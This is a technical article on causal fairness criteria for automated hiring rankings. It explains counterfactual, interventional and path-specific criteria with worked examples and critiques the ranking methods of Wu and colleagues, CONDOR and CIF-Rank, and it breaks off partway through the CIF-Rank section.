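# Causal fairness criteria for automated ranking and hiring

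## Causal effects, rankings and the three families of criteria

Causal fairness criteria test whether a protected attribute changes how a decision system treats people, and through which routes. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as gender or race, on which treatment should not depend. Researchers proposed most of these criteria from 2016 onwards, for yes-or-no decisions such as whether to grant a loan or a university place. Hiring software often ranks applicants by score instead, so each person's place depends on everyone else's score, and a recruiter reads the list from the top.

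### One list, several possible causes

Suppose an employer receives eight applications and will interview the first four people on the list that its software returns. (The example is fictional.)

| Place | Applicant | Gender | Experience (years) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tom | man | 10 | 90 |
| 2 | Anna | woman | 9 | 83 |
| 3 | Paul | man | 9 | 82 |
| 4 | Mark | man | 7 | 77 |
| 5 | Dana | woman | 7 | 74 |
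| 6 | Luke | man | 6 | 71 |
| 7 | Ruth | woman | 5 | 60 |
| 8 | Vera | woman | 3 | 47 |

Three of the four men get an interview, but only one of the four women does. This gap could arise because the software rewards experience, of which these women have less, because it deducts points from women, or both. Comparing people with equal experience does not show which explanation is correct. Dana scores three points below Mark, who also has seven years of experience, but Anna scores one point above Paul, who also has nine.

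Equal selection rates are no more informative than unequal ones. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) gives an example with 24 job applicants in which an employer hires 5 of 12 women and 5 of 12 men. For jobs with flexible hours, the employer hires one in four applicants of each sex, but for jobs with fixed hours it hires three in four women and one in two men. The overall rates match only because most of the women applied for the flexible jobs, which were harder to get.

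In the best-known real case, by contrast, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted about 44.3% of the men and 34.6% of the women who applied for graduate study in 1973, yet each department admitted the two sexes at roughly the same rate. More of the women had applied to the selective departments. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) point out in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* that this does not settle whether the outcome was fair. The statisticians who analysed the admissions thought that socialisation and schooling had steered women towards crowded fields, which one can call unfair without blaming any admissions officer.

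*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) proves that no criterion computed purely from the joint distribution of attribute, features, outcome and prediction can in general detect whether the attribute influences the prediction by an illegitimate route. The proof uses two causal models. In the first, the attribute affects a feature, that feature drives the outcome, and the best predictor is the feature itself. In the second, the attribute affects the outcome directly, the outcome affects a second feature, and the best predictor adds the attribute to that second feature. With suitable equations, both models produce the same joint distribution, so more data of the same kind would not distinguish them. Distinguishing them requires an assumption about how the data arose.

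### Graphs, equations and two kinds of "what if"

A causal graph is the usual way to write down such assumptions. It is a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly affect which others. The graph for the eight applicants has three arrows, from gender to experience, from gender to score, and from experience to score. Experience is a mediator, a variable that the protected attribute affects and that affects the score.

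A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable, made up of its direct causes and an error term. Write $A=1$ for a woman and $A=0$ for a man, $M$ for years of experience and $S$ for the score. The equations behind the list above are

$$M = 8 - 2A + U_M, \qquad S = 40 + 5M - 4A + U_S .$$

The software lowers women's average score in two ways. It gives five points per year of experience, and women in this labour market have two years less on average, for whatever reason. It also deducts four points from every woman. The error terms $U_M$ and $U_S$ stand for everything else that affects a person's experience or score.

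An intervention, written $do(A=a)$, sets the variable $A$ to the value $a$ for the whole population. In the model, we replace the equation for $A$ with the constant $a$ and recompute the other variables. The average score here is 80 under $do(A=0)$ and 66 under $do(A=1)$.

Those are also the plain averages of the four men and the four women, because nothing in this graph causes gender. When something does cause the attribute, the average outcome among people who have it can differ from the average if an intervention assigned it. *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017) gives a hiring example about criminal convictions, which some US states forbid employers to hold against applicants. In its invented data, nearly all the men have a conviction, nearly all the women do not, and the employer favours men. The observed hiring rates are almost equal, 5.95% with a conviction and 5.15%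 without, because the preference for men offsets a heavy penalty for convictions. If convictions were assigned at random, as in an intervention, the rates would be 3.5% with a conviction and 12.5% without.

A counterfactual describes what would have happened to one individual, given all that is known about them, had a variable been different. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) set out the standard three-step calculation in *Counterfactual Fairness*. For Dana, the steps are as follows.

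1. Infer the error terms. Dana is a woman with seven years' experience where the equation gives six, so $U_M = 1$. Her score of 74 is three points above the 71 that the equation gives for a woman with seven years, so $U_S = 3$.
2. Change the attribute, to $A=0$.
3. Recompute, keeping the error terms. Experience becomes $8+1=9$ years and the score $40+45+3=88$.

As a man, then, Dana would have scored 88, enough for second place if nobody else's score changed. The error terms carry over because they represent what is particular to Dana. Mark was a poor comparison because his error terms differ from hers. Both have seven years of experience, but that is a year below average for a man and a year above average for a woman. Matching on experience therefore pairs a relatively inexperienced man with a relatively experienced woman. For this reason, Kusner and colleagues insist that comparing two similar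 people is different from comparing one person with their own counterfactual.

Some people object to the idea of "Dana as a man", and the objection has weight. Kilbertus and colleagues call interventions on gender or race notoriously hard to conceptualise, and no trial can assign them at random. They prefer to intervene on something an experimenter can change, such as the name on an application. Kusner and colleagues answer that an intervention on race is shorthand for a set of narrower interventions, which may be feasible individually but not all at once, and that swapping names is one of these because it changes the perception of race. How hard the intervention is to define depends on which causal arrow it concerns. It is easy to say what it would mean for the software to read Dana's application as a man's, but much harder to say what it would mean for Dana to have had a man's career, which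 accounts for ten of the fourteen points between 74 and 88.

### Total, direct, indirect and path-specific effects

Splitting the fourteen points requires one more piece of notation. Let $S_a$ and $M_a$ be the score and the experience under $do(A=a)$, and let $S_{a,M_{a'}}$ be the score when gender is $a$ in the score equation but experience is what it would have been under $a'$. With men as the baseline:

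$$\text{Total effect} = E[S_1] - E[S_0] = 66 - 80 = -14$$

$$\text{Direct effect} = E[S_{1,M_0}] - E[S_0] = 76 - 80 = -4$$

$$\text{Indirect effect} = E[S_{0,M_1}] - E[S_0] = 70 - 80 = -10$$

The direct effect bypasses the mediator and the indirect effect passes through it. These definitions come from *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013), which dates from 2001 and uses hiring discrimination as one of its examples. In 1996, a US appeals court wrote that the central question in an employment-discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race or sex "and everything else had been the same". Pearl treats the direct effect as a literal translation of that test, in which the applicant's sex changes but the qualifications stay the same. The indirect effect predicts what difference would remain if employers could no longer find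 out an applicant's gender.

In the example, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total only because the equations are linear. Suppose the software instead credited men with five points per year of experience and women with four, and deducted nothing else. The total effect is then $64-80=-16$, the direct effect $72-80=-8$ and the indirect effect $70-80=-10$, so the direct and indirect effects sum to $-18$. Pearl's general rule is that the total equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change, from woman to man, which here gives $-8-8=-16$. Nabi and Shpitser define the indirect effect as the remainder, $E[S_1]-E[S_{1,M_0}]=-8$, so the direct and indirect effects always add up to the total. Two papers can therefore give different indirect effects for the same system and both be correct.

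When the attribute and the outcome share a cause, as in the conviction example, part of the observed gap comes from that cause and not from the attribute. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) uses a decomposition by Zhang and Bareinboim that separates this spurious effect from the direct and indirect effects. The spurious effect is the difference in outcomes that would remain between the two groups if both had the baseline value of the attribute.

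When there are several mediators, a single indirect effect can combine acceptable and unacceptable paths. Makhlouf and colleagues draw a hiring graph in which gender affects the decision directly, through education, and through hobbies, where a mechanical hobby mostly indicates that the applicant is a man. Education here is a resolving variable, meaning a mediator that people accept as a legitimate basis for the decision even if it differs between groups. The hobby is a proxy variable, which people reject because it mainly signals group membership. Classifying a mediator as one or the other is a moral or legal judgement that can't be calculated, and it can change with the job. Nabi and Shpitser, for example, think a fitness test may be appropriate for construction work but not for accounting.

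A path-specific effect is the part of the effect that travels along a chosen set of arrows $\pi$:

$$PSE_\pi = E[S_{1|\pi,\;0|\bar\pi}] - E[S_0].$$

The subscript means that the change from man to woman passes only along the paths in $\pi$. Along all other paths, $\bar\pi$, every variable behaves as if the person were still a man. In Pearl's construction, each equation takes the changed value of a cause if the arrow from that cause belongs to the chosen set, and the baseline value otherwise. In the hiring graph, the suspect paths are the direct one and the one through hobbies, so we compute the decision for a woman with a woman's hobbies and the education she would have had as a man. Makhlouf and colleagues do this for twelve invented applicants whose counterfactuals they stipulate. Eight of the twelve get the job in this mixed world, and nine would get it if all were men, so the effect is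 $-1/12$.

### Three families of criteria

Most causal criteria belong to one of three families. In the formulas, $\hat Y$ is the prediction or decision being examined. In a ranking, the score usually replaces it.

**Counterfactual fairness.** Kusner and colleagues call a predictor counterfactually fair if, for every person with protected attribute $a$ and other observed features $x$, for every prediction $y$ and for every alternative value $a'$,

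$$P(\hat Y_{a'}=y \mid x,a) = P(\hat Y_{a}=y \mid x,a),$$

where $\hat Y_{a'}$ is the prediction that the person would have received with attribute $a'$. Both sides describe the same person, with the same error terms. The condition is that changing the attribute, along with everything that follows from it, leaves the prediction's distribution as it was. Dana's 74 against 88 violates it. Deleting the four-point deduction does not repair the violation, since Dana would then score 78 as a woman and still 88 as a man. What does repair it, oddly enough, is to replace the deduction with a bonus of ten points for women, which cancels the effect of the missing two years.

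A counterfactually fair score may therefore need gender as an input. Kusner and colleagues prove this with the example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do members of one racial group, who drive no more aggressively than anyone else. A linear regression that predicts accidents from car colour alone is unfair to that group. Adding race to the regression makes it fair, because the coefficient on race cancels the influence of race that enters through car colour. An employer might struggle to use this remedy. Loftus and colleagues note that the law sometimes prohibits treating similar people differently because of a protected attribute.

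**Equality under intervention.** Here the requirement is

$$P(\hat Y=y \mid do(A=a)) = P(\hat Y=y \mid do(A=a')).$$

This criterion requires that the distribution of outcomes across the population be the same if everyone were a woman as if everyone were a man. Kusner and colleagues object that it constrains only an average effect, so a system could pass while discriminating strongly against half of the individuals and strongly in favour of the other half. Its advantage is that it does not depend on any individual's counterfactual. Kilbertus and colleagues use a version that intervenes on a proxy $P$ instead of the attribute, $P(\hat Y \mid do(P=p)) = P(\hat Y \mid do(P=p'))$. Stricter versions, which a later section covers, also fix other variables.

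**No effect along forbidden paths.** Once somebody has decided which paths are illegitimate, the criterion is

$$E[\hat Y_{a'|\pi,\;a|\bar\pi}] - E[\hat Y_a] = 0,$$

with $\pi$ the set of forbidden paths. *A causal framework for discovering and removing direct and indirect discrimination* (2016) proposed an early form of it, with one path set for the direct arrow and another for routes through proxies. Nabi and Shpitser put the effect between an upper and a lower bound, of which zero is the special case. If experience counts as a resolving variable in the running example, only the arrow from gender to score is forbidden, and deleting the four-point deduction is enough. Dana then still scores ten points less than she would have as a man, and the criterion permits it.

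This third formula is an average over a population, but it can be applied to individuals by conditioning on what is known about each of them. *PC-Fairness* (2019) does this in a single formula that covers many earlier criteria. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) makes the link to the first family explicit by treating counterfactual fairness as path-specific fairness that forbids every path and conditions on the person's features. The families therefore differ mainly in how many paths they forbid and how finely they divide the population. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) ranks these divisions from strongest to weakest requirement as equal decisions for each individual, equal expected decisions for people with the same data, and equal averages across everyone.

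Stronger criteria are harder to check. An ideal experiment could in principle test a claim about averages, but claims about individuals depend on the exact form of the structural equations. Loftus and colleagues show that different equations can imply the same effects for every intervention but different counterfactuals. Dana's 88 is exact only because the example specifies the equations.

### How software makes a ranking

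Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich (2022), in *Fairness in Ranking*, distinguish two ways of producing a ranked list. In score-based ranking somebody supplies a formula, the software computes each candidate's score, and sorting does the rest. In learning to rank, a model learns the scoring function from past examples, which may come as graded candidates, as pairs with a preferred member, or as whole ordered lists; it then predicts scores for new candidates and sorts on those. A learned ranker can pick up a bias that nobody wrote into it. Zehlike and colleagues illustrate this with eight university applicants, six of whom land by chance in the training data in an order that favours the men. The trained model may then place a man above a woman although her true score is higher. ("Counterfactual learning to rank", despite its name, is a different subject: it corrects for bias in the click data from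 which search engines learn.)

Often only the first $k$ places in a ranking, called the top-k, matter. Attention also falls off within the top-k. *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (Pitoura, Stefanidis and Koutrika, 2021) discusses this effect as position bias, the tendency of people to consider only the first few items. A small difference in score can therefore become a large difference in visibility.

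The usual fairness measure for such lists involves no causal model at all. Demographic parity holds when each group's share of those selected equals its share of the applicants. For a ranking, one checks this in the top-k or, more strictly, in every prefix of the list: the first two places, the first three, and so on, as nearly as whole numbers allow. For a group $G$ among $n$ applicants the condition is

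$$\frac{\text{members of } G \text{ in the first } k \text{ places}}{k} \approx \frac{\text{members of } G}{n}.$$

Women make up half of the eight applicants above but hold only one of the first four places. Swapping Mark and Dana would give women two of those four places.

Removing the four-point deduction has the same effect on the interview list. Dana rises to 78 and passes Mark, who has 77. The direct effect is less than a third of the average score gap, but it determines who gets the fourth interview. A parity rule would have required the same swap even if the software had deducted nothing and Mark had been ahead on experience alone. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) describes this as a general weakness of parity measures in hiring rankings. They can flag a gap that comes from a task-relevant feature such as education, and they can miss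 a system that looks balanced on average but consistently places members of one group below equally qualified members of another.

Mark's case illustrates a difficulty in applying any of the three families of criteria to rankings rather than individual decisions. Causal analysis commonly assumes that one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome. In a hiring example, Makhlouf and colleagues explain, this means that the decision on one candidate is independent of the decisions on all the others. A score can satisfy this assumption, but a place in a ranking cannot, because it depends on the other candidates. Mark loses his interview even though his gender, experience and score are unchanged. Anyone who wants a causal criterion for a ranking therefore has to choose whether to apply it to the scores, as the ranking version of counterfactual fairness does, or to the places.

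## Path-specific effects in a ranked list: Wu, Zhang and Wu (2018)

Wu, Zhang and Wu (2018), in *On Discrimination Discovery and Removal in Ranked Data using Causal Graph*, start with a finished ranking and the attributes of everyone in it. They aim to determine how much of the order comes from the protected attribute, directly or through proxies, and then produce a corrected ranking. They apply their criterion to scores, although they assume that an auditor sees only each person's position.

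### Ten applicants and two rankers

Wu and colleagues motivate the method with a recruiting example that has five applicants from a favoured race and five from a disfavoured one. Ranker 1 averages each applicant's interview and education marks. Ranker 2 does the same, then adds two points for applicants of the favoured race. The marks come from the paper, and the scores and places below are calculated from those marks.

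| Applicant | Race | Interview | Education | Ranker 1: score (place) | Ranker 2: score (place) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u6 | disfavoured | 5 | 5 | 5 (1) | 5 (1–3) |
| u8 | disfavoured | 4 | 5 | 4.5 (2) | 4.5 (4) |
| u7 | disfavoured | 4 | 4 | 4 (3) | 4 (5–6) |
| u10 | disfavoured | 2 | 5 | 3.5 (4) | 3.5 (7–8) |
| u9 | disfavoured | 3 | 3 | 3 (5–7) | 3 (9–10) |
| u4 | favoured | 4 | 2 | 3 (5–7) | 5 (1–3) |
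| u5 | favoured | 2 | 4 | 3 (5–7) | 5 (1–3) |
| u2 | favoured | 2 | 2 | 2 (8) | 4 (5–6) |
| u3 | favoured | 2 | 1 | 1.5 (9) | 3.5 (7–8) |
| u1 | favoured | 1 | 1 | 1 (10) | 3 (9–10) |

Ranker 1 gives the first four places to disfavoured applicants. Ranker 2 splits the first four, first six and first eight places evenly between the races, however ties are broken. A parity check therefore rejects Ranker 1, which ignores race, and passes Ranker 2, which uses it.

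Under Ranker 1, the favoured group averages 2.1 and the disfavoured group 4.0, because the disfavoured applicants happen to have better marks. The two-point bonus raises the favoured average to 4.1. Moving from the disfavoured to the favoured race therefore has a direct effect of $+2$, an indirect effect of $-1.9$ and a total effect of $+0.1$. A parity measure captures roughly the total effect, in which the indirect effect nearly cancels the bonus.

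The example depends on Wu and colleagues' judgement that interview marks and education are resolving variables. If the interviewers were prejudiced, Ranker 1 would pass their prejudice on. The example also depends on the rankers averaging the two marks. If they had added them instead, a two-point bonus would have counted for half as much, and disfavoured applicants would still have held the first two places.

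### From places to effects

Since a place depends on the other candidates, Wu and colleagues first convert places into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives person $i$ a score $s_i$ and sets the probability that $i$ ranks above $j$ to

$$p_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}}, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad s_i-s_j=\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}.$$

The fitting procedure searches for the scores that make the observed list most probable. It multiplies $p_{ij}$ over every pair in which $i$ ranks above $j$ and adjusts the scores by gradient descent to increase the product.

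Next comes the causal graph. The PC algorithm, which infers arrows from patterns of statistical independence, learns it from the attributes and the scores. (A later section covers how such learning can go wrong.) Wu and colleagues assume that nothing causes the protected attribute and that the score causes nothing else. For each combination of values of the score's direct causes they then fit a normal distribution to the scores of the people who have that combination. Write $a^+$ for the favoured group, $a^-$ for the disfavoured group and $q$ for the values of the score's other direct causes. The fitted means $\mu_{a,q}$ are all that the effects require:

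$$\text{Total effect}=\sum_q\left(\mu_{a^+,q}\,P(q\mid a^+)-\mu_{a^-,q}\,P(q\mid a^-)\right)$$

$$\text{Direct effect}=\sum_q\left(\mu_{a^+,q}-\mu_{a^-,q}\right)P(q\mid a^-)$$

$$\text{Indirect effect}=\sum_q\mu_{a^-,q}\left(P(q\mid a^+)-P(q\mid a^-)\right)$$

The baseline here is the disfavoured group, so a positive effect is an advantage for the favoured group. For the eight applicants in the previous section, the direct effect is therefore 4 points and the indirect effect is 10 points.

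This last formula treats every mediated path as forbidden. When only some mediators are proxies, Wu and colleagues use a longer one:

$$\sum_z \mu_{a^-,q}\prod_{G}P(g\mid a^+,\mathrm{pa}_G)\prod_{H}P(h\mid a^-,\mathrm{pa}_H)\prod_{O}P(o\mid \mathrm{pa}_O)\;-\;\sum_q\mu_{a^-,q}P(q\mid a^-)$$

The first sum runs over all values $z$ of the unprotected attributes, and $\mathrm{pa}$ stands for a variable's other direct causes. $G$ contains the variables that the protected attribute affects directly as the first step of a forbidden path. The formula treats these variables as if the person belonged to the favoured group. It treats the attribute's other direct effects, $H$, as if the person still belonged to the disfavoured group. The remaining variables, $O$, depend on their causes as usual.

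The sorting into $G$ and $H$ fails when a forbidden and a permitted path begin with the same arrow. This happens in an example from Wu's (2020) dissertation, *Achieving Causal Fairness in Machine Learning*, which reprints the ranking method. The example uses US census data on income, with education as the proxy. Sex affects marital status, which in turn affects income both through education and along paths that avoid it. The data therefore only place the indirect effect of sex on the probability of a high income between $-0.114$ and $0.361$, a range too wide to tell whether there is any discrimination.

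### Detecting an effect and removing it

An effect of four points means little without a scale. Wu and colleagues' detection algorithm, FDetect, divides each effect by the favoured group's mean score:

$$DE_d=\frac{\text{direct effect}}{E[S\mid a^+]},\qquad DE_i=\frac{\text{effect through proxies}}{E[S\mid a^+]}.$$

The method reports discrimination when a ratio exceeds a threshold $\tau$, and repeats the test with the groups swapped to catch discrimination in the other direction. Wu and colleagues set $\tau=0.05$, citing the UK's Equality and Human Rights Commission, which treats a gender pay gap of 5% as significant.

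If FDetect finds something, a second algorithm, FRank, repairs the list. It looks for new means $\mu'_{a,q}$ that satisfy the threshold for both effects in both directions while staying as close as possible to the old ones:

$$\text{minimise}\quad\sum_{a,q}\frac{(\mu_{a,q}-\mu'_{a,q})^2}{\sigma_{a,q}^2}.$$

This is a quadratic programme, a standard kind of optimisation problem. Dividing by the variance penalises a shift less when the group's scores are widely spread. Everyone with the same profile then receives the same adjustment, $s'_i=s_i+(\mu'_{a,q}-\mu_{a,q})$, and the algorithm sorts the list again. Two women with the same education and interview mark therefore keep their relative order.

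### The loan experiment

Wu and colleagues tested both algorithms on German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, so their evidence does not come from hiring. They kept eight of its twenty attributes for the causal analysis, with age as the protected attribute and housing as the proxy, and made three rankings themselves. The first sorts applicants by an equally weighted sum of all the attributes, the second leaves age out of that sum, and the third sorts by credit amount.

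For comparison, they computed three parity measures, rRD, rND and rKL, by Ke Yang and Julia Stoyanovich. Each compares a group's share of the top 10, the top 20 and so on with its share of the whole list, gives early places more weight, and runs from 0 (perfect parity) to 1. They also applied the rule behind FA\*IR, an earlier fair-ranking algorithm, that every prefix of the ranking must contain a minimum number of protected candidates.

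| Ranking | Direct ($DE_d$) | Through housing ($DE_i$) | rRD | rND | rKL | First place to fail FA\*IR's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attributes | 0.231 | 0.055 | 0.590 | 0.440 | 0.204 | 3rd |
| All but age | 0.026 | 0.061 | 0.160 | 0.102 | 0.022 | 5th |
| Credit amount | 0.005 | 0.013 | 0.109 | 0.070 | 0.008 | 20th |

The correct verdicts for the first two rankings follow from how Wu and colleagues built them. Age and housing both enter the sum used for the first ranking, and only housing enters the sum used for the second. FDetect gets all four verdicts right, which no parity measure could have done, since none separates direct from indirect effects. Both housing values are only just above the threshold of 0.05, though, at 0.055 and 0.061.

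The third ranking is weaker evidence. FDetect finds no discrimination in it. Of the parity measures, rRD and rND exceed the 0.05 threshold and rKL does not. (The paper's text attributes these results to the wrong measures.) Wu and colleagues take the disagreement as a sign that parity measures can mislead, but nobody knows the true effect of age on credit amount in these data. They also chose the threshold themselves, because Yang and Stoyanovich had proposed none.

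The removal test compared FRank with FA\*IR, which promotes protected candidates wherever a prefix of the ranking has too few, and with FairGen, which interleaves the groups in a chosen proportion. Each cell gives the direct measure, then the measure through housing.

| Ranking | Before | FRank | FairGen | FA\*IR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attributes | 0.231 / 0.055 | 0.050 / 0.050 | 0.234 / 0.064 | 0.077 / 0.066 |
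| All but age | 0.026 / 0.061 | 0.029 / 0.050 | 0.246 / 0.060 | 0.022 / 0.061 |
| Credit amount | 0.005 / 0.013 | 0.005 / 0.013 | 0.250 / 0.012 | 0.003 / 0.013 |

Only FRank meets the threshold throughout, as expected, since it is the only one of the three methods designed to do so. FairGen's result on credit amount is more informative. Mixing the ages in a set proportion raised the direct measure from 0.005 to 0.250, so enforcing parity created a direct effect where FDetect had found almost none.

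FRank disturbed the ranking by all attributes more than FairGen or FA\*IR did on both reported distances, although Wu and colleagues describe the disturbance it causes as relatively small. On the ranking without age, it disturbed the order far less than FairGen but about twenty times as much as FA\*IR. The absolute distances are not reliable, because people's total displacement must lie between one and two times the number of pairs that change order, and the published figures fall outside that range.

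Wu and colleagues intend FRank partly for cleaning training data, but the loan experiment does not test this use. Wu did test it for the method's predecessor, which handles yes-or-no outcomes, on Dutch census data about who holds a high-income occupation. The repair cut the direct effect of sex from 0.220 to 0.049. But four kinds of classifier trained on the repaired data made predictions with direct effects between 0.059 and 0.103, all above the threshold again.

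### When a fair score gives a fair shortlist

An employer who invites everyone above some score $\theta$ turns the ranking into a yes-or-no decision. Wu and colleagues ask whether a small effect on the score guarantees a small effect on that decision. With normally distributed scores, the chance of selection for someone in group $a$ with profile $q$ is

$$P(S\ge\theta\mid a,q)=\frac12\left[1-\operatorname{erf}\left(\frac{\theta-\mu_{a,q}}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right)\right],$$

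where erf, the error function, measures areas under the normal curve. The direct effect on the decision is the difference between the two groups' chances, averaged over the profiles of the disfavoured group. Their theorem states that this effect is at most $\tau$ if

$$\text{direct effect on the score}\;\le\;\frac{2\sqrt2\,(\tau-\beta_t)\,\sigma}{\alpha_t}.$$

Here $t$ is the largest value of $(\mu_{a^+,q}-\mu_{a^-,q})/(2\sqrt2\,\sigma)$ over all profiles, $\alpha_t=\operatorname{erf}(t)/t$, and $\beta_t$ is a correction that approaches zero as the gaps shrink. For small gaps, the condition simplifies, and the effect on the chance of selection is at most about $0.4/\sigma$ times the effect on the score. The factor 0.4 is the peak height of the standard normal curve, which limits how many people a small shift in scores can move across any cutoff.

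The theorem assumes that scores have the same variance $\sigma^2$ across groups and profiles, and that $\theta\ge\mu_{a^+,q}\ge\mu_{a^-,q}$ for every profile. So within each profile the favoured group never has the lower mean, and no more than half of the people with even the best profile pass the cut-off. Such a high cut-off may suit a competitive vacancy but not a first screening that most well-qualified people pass.

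Suppose the four-point deduction from the previous section applies and $\sigma$ is 10 points. The bound is then 16 percentage points. Among applicants with a given profile, a cut-off ten points above the men's mean lets through 15.9% of men and 8.1% of women. At twenty points above, the figures are 2.3% and 0.8%. The difference shrinks from about eight percentage points to one and a half, but men go from being about twice as likely as women to get through to nearly three times as likely. Because the theorem bounds the difference, its guarantee becomes easier to meet as the shortlist gets shorter, even though women's relative disadvantage gets worse.

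Equal variance matters just as much. If men and women have the same mean score but standard deviations of 12 and 8, the direct effect on the score is zero, but a cut-off 20 points above the mean admits 4.8% of the men and 0.6% of the women. FRank would not remove this gap, because it adjusts only the means.

Indirect effects are harder to carry over from scores to decisions. Suppose all women have seven years of experience, while half the men have four and half have ten. If the score rises by the same amount with every year, the difference in experience has no effect on the average score, but a high cut-off selects only men. Wu and colleagues state a second theorem for indirect effects, with an extra constant in the condition, but the theorem as printed cannot hold in general. Because the constant contains the highest group mean, adding a large enough number to every score and to the cut-off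 would satisfy the condition for any ranking without changing any decision.

### An arbitrary zero and an infinite fit

Adding a number to every score also exposes a problem in FDetect. The Bradley–Terry model depends only on differences between scores, so the shift doesn't affect how well it fits. The direct and indirect effects don't change either, but FDetect divides them by the favoured group's mean score, and the shift changes that mean.

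For the eight applicants, the direct effect is 4 and the men's mean is 80, so the ratio is exactly 0.05, which does not exceed the threshold. Subtracting 20 from everyone's score leaves the ranking unchanged but raises the ratio to $4/60\approx0.067$, which exceeds the threshold. Shifting the scores would also change the loan results. Adding a quarter of the favoured group's mean to every score would lower the two housing measures from 0.055 and 0.061 to 0.044 and 0.049, removing both verdicts of indirect discrimination. Subtracting three quarters of the mean would raise the housing measure for credit amount from 0.013 to 0.052.

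A pay gap does not have this problem, because zero pay is a real quantity. The zero for Bradley–Terry scores has to be chosen, and Wu and colleagues do not state their choice. The common convention of making the scores average zero would work particularly badly here. If the favoured group makes up a share $p$ of the list, its mean is then always $(1-p)$ times the gap between the groups, so the total effect divided by that mean is $1/(1-p)$ whatever the size of the gap. Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores would avoid this and match the cut-off theorem, where effects are already measured relative to $\sigma$.

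A second problem is that when the model is fitted to one complete list, no finite set of scores fits best. If A ranks above B, a gap of 1 between their scores gives this order a probability of 0.73, a gap of 5 gives 0.993, and larger gaps raise it further. The same happens in a list of a thousand people, because all the pairwise comparisons agree with one another and stretching every gap makes the list more probable. A best fit with finite scores requires that, however the people are divided into two groups, someone in each group ranks above someone in the other at least once. A single list fails this condition because the person at the top never ranks below anybody.

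Wu and colleagues note that the function to be minimised is convex, which makes gradient descent efficient. But a convex function can keep falling without ever reaching a minimum, as $e^{-x}$ does. The software returns finite scores because it stops at some point or because somebody adds a penalty for large scores. Multiplying all the scores by the same factor would not change FDetect's ratios, but the stopping rule or penalty also affects the relative spacing of the scores, which does change the ratios.

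A single list also doesn't show how far apart the scores are. Among the eight applicants, Anna scored one point more than Paul, and Ruth scored thirteen more than Vera, but each pair occupies neighbouring places, so the two gaps look the same in the list. With a given fitting procedure, the fitted score depends only on the place, so the three loan rankings would all receive the same thousand scores, assigned to different people.

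This weakens FRank's guarantee as well. Wu and colleagues reason that the new list is free of discrimination because the shifted scores are. But someone who has only the new list and refits the model to it will get the original thousand scores in a new order, and those may not meet the threshold.

Both problems come from converting places to scores. An employer auditing its own software would normally have the real scores and could apply the effect formulas to them directly, though it would still need a sensible scale for the threshold. Wu keeps the Bradley–Terry step in the dissertation and leaves the comparison with other score models to future work.

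### Testing the places themselves

In *Auditing for Demographic Bias in Opaque Rankings*, Ferrara, Abrate and colleagues (2026) start from the same input, a single list from a system that the auditor cannot query, and do not use scores. They test whether the ranking is independent of the protected attributes given the task-relevant features. Their method, CONDOR, measures how similar each pair of people is in features, protected attributes and rank. It removes the part of the protected-attribute and rank similarities that the features can predict, then computes how strongly the remainders are associated, on a scale from 0 to 1.

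CONDOR tests whether an association is larger than chance would produce. It keeps the list and the features fixed and redraws everyone's protected attributes a thousand times from a model that predicts them from the features. Because the list is fixed, the test does not require people's places in it to be independent of one another. The test is exact if the model is correct.

Ferrara and colleagues pair this with a second test that ignores the features. If the ranking is unrelated to the protected attributes in both tests, they conclude that the attributes don't influence it. If the relation disappears once the features are known, they call the influence indirect, and if it persists, they call it direct. They assume that nothing causes the protected attributes and that the features do affect the ranking.

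CONDOR cannot produce an arbitrary zero or an infinite score, but it addresses a narrower question than Wu and colleagues do. It has no separate category for proxies. If the auditor lists zip code among the task-relevant features, discrimination through zip code counts as indirect, together with the influence of education. If the auditor leaves zip code out, the same discrimination can look direct. CONDOR also does not correct the ranked list. Its scores are not comparable between datasets, so Ferrara and colleagues rely on the significance test for a verdict.

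Its sensitivity also varies. In one experiment, Ferrara and colleagues ranked real criminal defendants from COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending, by a mixture of two predictions, one from task-relevant features and one from protected attributes. When the prediction from protected attributes had a weight below one half, neither CONDOR nor the three methods they compared it with detected any influence. The researchers count this as correct because the influence was small, but an auditor using such a test could miss a modest deduction like the one that kept Dana from getting an interview.

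## Ranking applicants by counterfactual scores: Yang, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2021)

*Causal Intersectionality and Fair Ranking* (Yang, Loftus and Stoyanovich, 2021) presents CIF-Rank, a method that ranks applicants by counterfactual scores. An applicant's counterfactual score is the score they would have had, according to the causal model, as a member of a chosen reference group. The method can handle several protected attributes at once. It uses the software's actual scores and a causal graph that people choose in advance, whereas Wu and colleagues estimated scores from applicants' places in the ranking and learned the graph from data.

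### The procedure and the definition

The paper's main example is a moving company that ranks applicants by a qualification score $Y$. Gender $G$ and race $R$ affect this score directly and can also affect it through $X$, the result of a weight-lifting test. CIF-Rank has three steps.

1. Fit the causal model. This means estimating one equation for $X$ from gender and race, and another for $Y$ from $X$, gender and race. Whatever the equations leave unexplained about a person serves as an estimate of that person's error terms.
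2. Move everyone to one reference group, with gender $g_0$ and race $r_0$, and recompute their scores with their own error terms. Yang and colleagues use the most disadvantaged group, here Black women.
3. Sort by the recomputed scores.

The second step depends on whether weight-lifting counts as a resolving variable. If it does not, the method recomputes it along with the score:

$$X'_i=f_X(g_0,r_0)+\epsilon^X_i,\qquad Y'_i=f_Y(X'_i,g_0,r_0)+\epsilon^Y_i .$$

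If weight-lifting is resolving, each applicant keeps the observed result $x_i$, and only the direct effects of gender and race disappear:

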